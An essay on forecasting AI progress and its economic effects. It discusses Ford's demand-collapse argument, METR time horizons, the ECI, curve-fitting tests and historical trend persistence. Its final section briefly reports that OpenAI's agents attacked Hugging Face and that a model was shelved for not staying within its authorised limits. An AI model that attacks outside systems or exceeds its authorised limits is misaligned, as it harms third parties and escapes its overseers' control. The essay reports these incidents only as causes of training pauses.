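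In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas calculates how severe a collapse could be. In the example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20. Cheaper goods raise spending that does not depend on income from 38 to just 40, because people already have enough of most things. Output then falls from 100 to 52.

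This basic version has no investment, which makes it far too pessimistic. With the same numbers, output would start to shrink once labour's share fell below about 57%, a drop of only three percentage points. In the United States, labour's share has fallen to a record low without a collapse in output. Imas then adds investment, which would have to rise from 15% to more than 50% of output to prevent a slump if labour's share fell to 5%. Investment that high is hard to imagine, since even China has invested only around 40% of its GDP for two decades, but so is a labour share that low.

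Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink. He expects the change to be gradual, owners to find new things to buy, and governments to act before output falls. His preferred policy is a fund like Alaska's, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. He also describes a danger opposite to Ford's problem of too little spending. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell and colleagues, low wages leave young workers with too little to save, so the stock of capital shrinks over generations.

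### Jobs and spending in 2026

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young workers. Ford had expected automation to hit entry-level jobs for graduates especially hard. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported early signs of this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and young people earn too small a share of the country's wages for this gap alone to cause a slump.

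Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and that AI was cited as a main reason in over half of the cases. Even if AI caused all of these layoffs, they affected less than 0.1% of America's 160 million workers. On the figures in the layoff example, firms would have to replace about eight million people (5% of the workforce) to reduce American consumer spending by 1%, or roughly $220 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to increase their combined capital spending by more than that in 2026, by about $315 billion, although part of the increase will pay for imported chips.

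Wage income also appears to be growing. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so total real wages would have fallen only if Americans had worked at least 1% fewer hours. Workers are receiving a smaller share of a larger output, which has not yet reduced what they can buy.

Consumer spending may also depend on AI through share prices. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks high share prices have supported American spending more than the construction of AI infrastructure has. That is evidence against the layoff model's assumption that owners spend nothing. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce demand even if AI had replaced no workers, and Bivens considers share prices a more fragile support than construction.

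If Ford's loop had begun, total wages would be falling while productivity rose quickly. Consumer sales would drop even as prices or interest rates came down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would also expect profits to fall in competitive industries that had just laid off many of their workers, even though cheaper production normally raises profits. Research budgets and orders for AI would fall last, whereas when an investment bubble collapses, AI spending falls first and consumers cut back afterwards. In 2026, real hourly pay was rising, productivity growth was modest, and AI investment was still booming.

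### Whether AI progress needs consumers

The last step in Ford's argument, that weak demand slows technological progress, has the least support. The layoff model covers a single period and does not include AI research, so it cannot show whether progress would slow. Its main result, that competing firms buy more AI than is good for them, even suggests the opposite. The first warning sign on Ford's own list is weak consumer spending that pushes investment towards labour-saving technology.

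A slump would reduce the work firms need done, but AI's share of that work could grow faster than the total shrank. If output fell by 20% while AI's share of tasks doubled from 10% to 20%, firms would still buy 60% more work from AI. Falling output would hurt AI companies' sales mainly after AI had taken over most of the tasks it could do. Their funding could suffer much earlier, because they depend on investors who expect rapid growth and because firms invest less in the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe.

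Ford holds that all production ultimately serves consumers. In an online discussion of his book, he gave the example of steel, which counts towards GDP only when someone buys the car made from it. That is correct for steel, but a data centre counts as investment when a company builds it. In the book, Ford does include business investment in GDP, but he says that firms invest because they expect consumers to spend later. That is usually true, but the wait can be long. China's economy grew rapidly for decades while households consumed less than half of what it produced, though exports also helped.

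Governments could also replace consumers as customers. In the early 1960s, American military and space programmes bought nearly all integrated circuits, years before consumers had any use for them. A government that considered AI essential to its military power could keep paying for research through a recession. This would be expensive but possible. The four largest technology firms' capital spending in 2026 equals about 2% of American GDP, compared with about 3% for US defence spending.

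## How to test which curve a trend follows

Later data refuted both von Foerster's formula and the four-hour ceiling on AI task length, because each implied a number that someone could check. Many claims about exponential trends imply no such number. For example, no data can disprove the claim that a trend will bend eventually. The steps below, in the order a forecaster should take them, turn such a claim into a test. Most of the work comes before the new data arrive, because nearly any curve will fit old data if its author can still adjust it.

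### Fix the measure and the rival curves first

The improvement measured from a single release can depend heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for the model, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had horizons of about 2 hours 20 minutes and 25 minutes on the same tasks. The horizon therefore roughly doubled at the 50% success rate but rose by only about two minutes at 80%.

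The starting date of a supposed new trend matters just as much. Anthropic's capability index rose in a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, and the company then estimated how much steeper the line had become. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, compares two of the company's estimates. If the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, a little over two months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four.

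The second estimate depends on one jump between two models. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained another 34 points in the following six months. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the old rate is only about 29 points for the whole year after October 2025, so the steeper line's first prediction was too high.

A forecaster should write down the measure, the success rate, which models count (released ones only, or internal ones too) and when any new trend began. The numbers for each rival curve should also be fixed. If the forecaster can raise a logistic curve's ceiling after every record, no record can refute the curve, so it can't be tested against an exponential.

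### Choose the scale and the kind of error

A logarithmic scale suits any series whose errors are proportional to its size, as METR's are. The forecaster must also decide whether a surprise fades or lasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared two models of how the cost of a technology falls. In the first, costs scatter around a fixed line:

y(t) = y(0) + μ·t + e(t)

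Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change and e(t) that year's deviation from the line. The second model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In the second model, a random walk, each year's surprise, n(t), becomes part of the next year's starting point. Suppose a technology gets about 10% cheaper every year until a shortage leaves its price 20% above the trend line. The first model forecasts a return to the line within a year. The second forecasts that the price will resume its 10% annual fall from the higher level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

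AI trends contain both temporary and permanent surprises. An unlucky choice of test tasks distorts a score only until the tasks change, whereas a new method such as reasoning raises capability permanently. METR also tests models on the same tasks, so its estimates of their time horizons share many errors. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of their line more than any single model's horizon.

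How to interpret a bend depends on whether scores scatter around a fixed line or follow a random walk. If they scatter around a fixed line, three models in a row below it are good evidence of a slowdown. If they follow a random walk, one bad year can leave all the later points below the old line even after growth returns to normal, so only continued slow growth is evidence of a slowdown.

### Fit on early data and score on later data

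An out-of-sample test checks a fitted curve against data not used to fit it. Forecasters can do this with existing data by running a hindcast, in which they fit the curve using only data from before some past date and compare its forecast with what happened afterward.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and METR's long-run doubling time was 207 days. According to the 2026 post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report also mentioned that the horizon might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. For Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of 3.2 hours and a four-month doubling time gives 7.2 hours. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

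The faster forecast did better, and the slower one fell outside the interval. But the starting value was uncertain too. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 1.8 hours, the top of its own interval, the slower rate gives 5.7 hours, which is just inside. This hindcast favours the faster trend but doesn't quite rule out the slower one.

Kwa and colleagues also tested the trend backwards by fitting a line to the models of 2023–2025, leaving out the shortest tasks. The line agreed with the trend since 2019. This is reassuring about the choice of tasks but much weaker evidence about the future, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit the past data almost as well as an exponential.

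They published a forecast that others can score. If the long-run trend continued, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks (167 working hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval leaves out future changes in the trend, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach one-month tasks in spring 2027 if task length doubled every four months, or in late summer 2028 if it doubled every eight. Their central date now looks too late even at the slower rate.

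### Charge for extra parameters

A curve with more adjustable numbers will fit old data more closely even if it is wrong. Scoring on later data exposes this automatically. When there are too few later data, a forecaster can add a penalty instead. A common one is the Akaike information criterion, here with its correction for small samples:

n·ln(E) + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1)

where n is the number of data points, E the mean squared error and k the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the errors. The curve with the lowest total wins.

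With 15 models, about what METR had in 2025, an exponential has a k of 3 and a logistic a k of 4. The logistic's squared error must be at least 22% lower than the exponential's to justify the extra parameter for its ceiling. Two S-curves multiplied together have a k of 7, so their squared error must be at least 77% lower. The combined model of Ge and colleagues had an error 40% lower than METR's exponential, which would not justify its extra parameters even if the two errors were comparable.

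No penalty can extract a ceiling from data that lie far below it.

### Check whether the measure has a ceiling of its own

Any test scored from 0 to 100% produces an S-curve, even if ability grows steadily. If a model solves 10% of a set of tasks and its odds of solving a task triple every year, its scores in the next five years will be 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to 6 even though the odds keep tripling.

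Second Thoughts gives the example of language models, which by 2018 did better than people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. The benchmark score had run out of room to rise while the technology could still improve a great deal.

METR's longest tasks set a similar limit on the time horizon it can measure. So before interpreting a flattening curve as a plateau, forecasters should check how many of the hardest tasks the best models still fail. If the models fail only a few, forecasters need harder tasks. An index that links easy and hard tests on one scale, such as the ECI, postpones the problem but still needs tests that the best models cannot yet pass.

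### Plot progress against inputs as well as time

If capability bends downwards when plotted against time, plotting it against the logarithm of training compute can show why. A straight line on the second chart means that companies have slowed their spending, and progress could recover if spending does. If that line also bends downwards, each further multiple of compute is adding less capability.

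At the seven ECI points per tripling that Cunningham and colleagues used, compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency growing threefold should together add about 17 points a year. If compute only doubled each year while efficiency still tripled, the index would gain about 11 points, and the line would be a third less steep without any technical limit.

Inputs also matter when a trend appears to accelerate, because a single model above the trend may just have used far more compute. Todd also suggested checking the price companies pay to rent computing power. If algorithms improve faster than factories can supply chips, each chip becomes more valuable and its rental price should rise. But a boom in demand from ordinary customers would also raise the price, so a rise is only supporting evidence.

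*METR Time Horizons* makes a forecast of this kind. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in METR's earlier estimate, and attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Much as Ord argued, growth should slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of spending, which the post forecasts for 2026 or 2027. This is a better forecast than a fitted S-curve because it gives a cause and a date, and can be tested. If reinforcement learning stops outgrowing total compute and horizons still grow tenfold a year, the explanation is wrong.

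### How often trends persist

A forecaster also needs a default level of trust in a trend before running any new test. The most systematic evidence for setting it comes from Farmer and Lafond, who collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, computer memory and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 8,212 forecasts of costs already on record, starting from every possible year and using only the five most recent yearly changes each time.

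For a random walk with independent surprises, the expected squared error is

K²·(m−1)/(m−3)·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a yearly surprise, m the number of past changes used, and τ the number of years ahead. The term τ comes from surprises that accumulate along the way. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the average rate from a short record, and it dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. The table gives the typical error, the square root of that formula, in multiples of K.

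| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

The measured squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each surprise carry over into the next year, the predicted errors closely matched those in the hindcasts at almost every forecast length up to 20 years.

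They then forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2030, their formula gives a median of $0.15 and a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, so a fall in price was very likely even though the price could differ from the median by a factor of eight.

These results favour persistence. Forecasts improved when they used longer records, as expected if average rates stay roughly constant. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. There was no sign of a general acceleration. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though far fewer records were long enough to test this.

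Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies makes trends look more durable than they were. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which no forecaster could have done at the time. That excluded nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil. Many of the remaining series track chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of making those chemicals.

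The AI trends are also much faster than anything in these records, and faster technologies had larger surprises. On average, K was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A horizon that doubles every four months has a rate of 2.08, which would make K about 1.6 and the typical yearly surprise a factor of five. METR's horizons have stayed much closer to their trend line than that, so the rule probably overestimates K at such speeds, but it is still a reason to distrust narrow forecasts for fast trends.

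Astral Codex Ten collects cases in which experts predicted a plateau too early. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, and it kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates was about to ease. South Korea's decline may finally have eased last year. Both trends had limits, but the forecasters had no good reason to expect them within the next few years.

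Air speed records did plateau. Jets replaced propellers, and each generation of engines improved until it reached its limits. The record for aircraft with air-breathing engines has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since 1976. Scott Alexander argues that a good engineer could have calculated the top speed those engines would reach, and a good economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next kind. The plateau also depends on whether rockets count, because the X-15, a rocket plane, flew twice as fast in 1967.

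Alexander chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how often plateaus arrive when predicted. They do suggest that a prediction of a plateau is more believable when it rests on a specific cause. Someone could have worked out the cause of the air speed plateau beforehand, while the early predictions mostly reflected a feeling that growth had gone on long enough.

For a trend that nobody understands, his rule of thumb can give probabilities as well as a median. If a trend last changed T years ago, and the observer has arrived at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is

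T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes T 7 and the chance of a change within two years 2/9, or 22%. But if the release of reasoning models in September 2024 counts as the last change, T is little more than 2 and the chance is nearly half. The rule covers changes in either direction, so a high probability of change does not imply a high probability of a plateau.

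### Two forecasts and what would decide them

The last step is to state what result would change your mind. The table extends two series at competing rates, the horizon from 12 hours in February 2026 and the ECI from 167 in September 2026.

| Forecast | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | 34 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| Horizon doubles every 8 months | 20 hours | 34 hours | 96 hours |
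| ECI gains 15 points a year | 175 | 182 | 197 |
| ECI gains 1.9 times as much | 181 | 195 | 224 |

The horizon forecasts differ by a factor of 2.8 after a year, but measurement error could hide that difference. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, said of the 12-hour result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the true starting horizon was between 5 and 66 hours, the faster forecast for February 2027 ranges from 40 to 528 hours and the slower one from 14 to 187, so a measurement of 100 hours would fit both.

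Better tasks would show sooner which forecast is right. METR's intervals for models like GPT-5 ran from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, and the two forecasts differ by a factor of two after eight months. But both forecasts passed 16 hours, the limit of METR's old tasks, by June 2026, so those tasks cannot show which is right, even after a longer wait.

The 80% horizon is more useful for now. Naam put it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By December, the best models should have an 80% horizon of 16 hours if it doubles every four months, or 8 hours if it doubles every eight months.

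Estimating one measure from another is a poor substitute for measuring it directly. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had gained about eight points on Anthropic's index in two months, converted this gain into 2.86 doublings, and arrived at a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR could establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Since 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons, Naam's figure for the 80% horizon suggests a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours, far below the forecast.

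The ECI can distinguish the forecasts sooner because its scores are less noisy relative to the gaps between them. Claude Mythos Preview scored about five points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, so suppose that the best score typically deviates from its trend by three points, from measurement error and release timing combined. The persistent and accelerated forecasts differ by 13.5 points after a year, but they are already six points apart, twice the typical deviation, after a little over five months. The public index could therefore distinguish them by about March 2027.

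Smaller changes take longer to detect. If progress sped up only 1.4 times, as in METR's estimate that includes other companies' models, the ECI would reach 188 in September 2027. That is only six points above the persistent forecast, so detecting the change would take the full year. If progress slowed to half its present rate, the ECI would reach about 174.5, and detecting the slowdown would take nearly ten months.

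A forecaster who expects persistence could therefore commit to dropping that view if the best score in September 2027 is below 178 or above 189. These limits are roughly halfway between the persistence forecast and its rivals, so scores near them should shift opinion only a little. With a typical deviation of three points, a score of 189 would be only about 1.5 times as likely under acceleration as under persistence, while 190 would be about 6.5 times as likely.

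### What each reading predicts

No single data series can settle the whole dispute, because software progress might explode while the economy barely changes. The table shows what each view predicts for four measures over the next few years.

| Measure | Persistence | Explosion | Self-limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Grows about fivefold a year, then 3.6-fold once runs stop getting longer | No need for faster growth, if better software is enough | Growth falls well below 3.6-fold as money, power or demand runs short |
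| Capability | ECI gains about 15 points a year | Yearly gains keep rising, with no matching rise in compute growth | Yearly gains shrink, on tests that still have room at the top |
| Research cost of an equal gain | Rises at a steady rate, and budgets keep up | Falls, as AI does more of the work on the same chips | Rises faster than budgets |
| Productivity growth | Stays near 2% a year | Keeps rising, past the 3% of the Internet boom | Returns to about 1.5%, perhaps after a temporary boom |

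Training compute is the least useful measure for detecting an explosion, since a feedback loop of software improvements could run on existing chips. It is the best early indicator of self-limitation, because companies have to order chips and power years before they use them.

In principle, research cost is the best measure for telling which curve a trend follows, but most of the figures are secret. They need to include the cost of running AI agents as well as salaries and training.

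Nordhaus's tests can confirm that an explosion has reached the wider economy, but productivity will be the last measure to respond, so a flat result over the next two years would reveal very little about AI research. The rows are more informative together than any one is alone. Rising capability with flat productivity is consistent with slow adoption or weak links. Rising capability with falling investment would suggest a shortage of money rather than of ideas.

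### When companies slow down on purpose

In 2026, AI companies sometimes paused training by choice. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026).

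More pauses may follow. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

A bend that comes from such a decision is not evidence of a natural ceiling. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-week pause would reduce the gain by about 0.6 points, too little to notice. A three-month pause across the industry would reduce it by nearly four. The best score in September 2027 would then be about 178, the level at which the forecaster above had promised to give up on persistence, even though progress had continued at its old rate whenever the companies were working.

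Withholding a model can flatten the public curve even if training continues. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. A public index leaves out that model's capabilities. Conversely, a company that releases several months of withheld progress at once will seem to have accelerated.

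The forecaster should therefore keep a dated record of pauses and decide in advance how to treat them. Subtracting the idle months helps, but it probably overcorrects, since researchers can keep improving algorithms while training is on hold. Progress per unit of training compute is a better guide, because a company uses no training compute during a pause. When a company shelves a release, scores for the unreleased model would help most, if the company let outsiders see them.

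Repeated pauses would be harder to classify. If more capable models cause more serious incidents, and each incident leads companies or governments to slow down, then growth is limiting itself through people's choices, much as rising incomes ended the hyperbolic growth of population. But a pause can be reversed far more quickly than decades of smaller families, since a company can restart a training run in a day.
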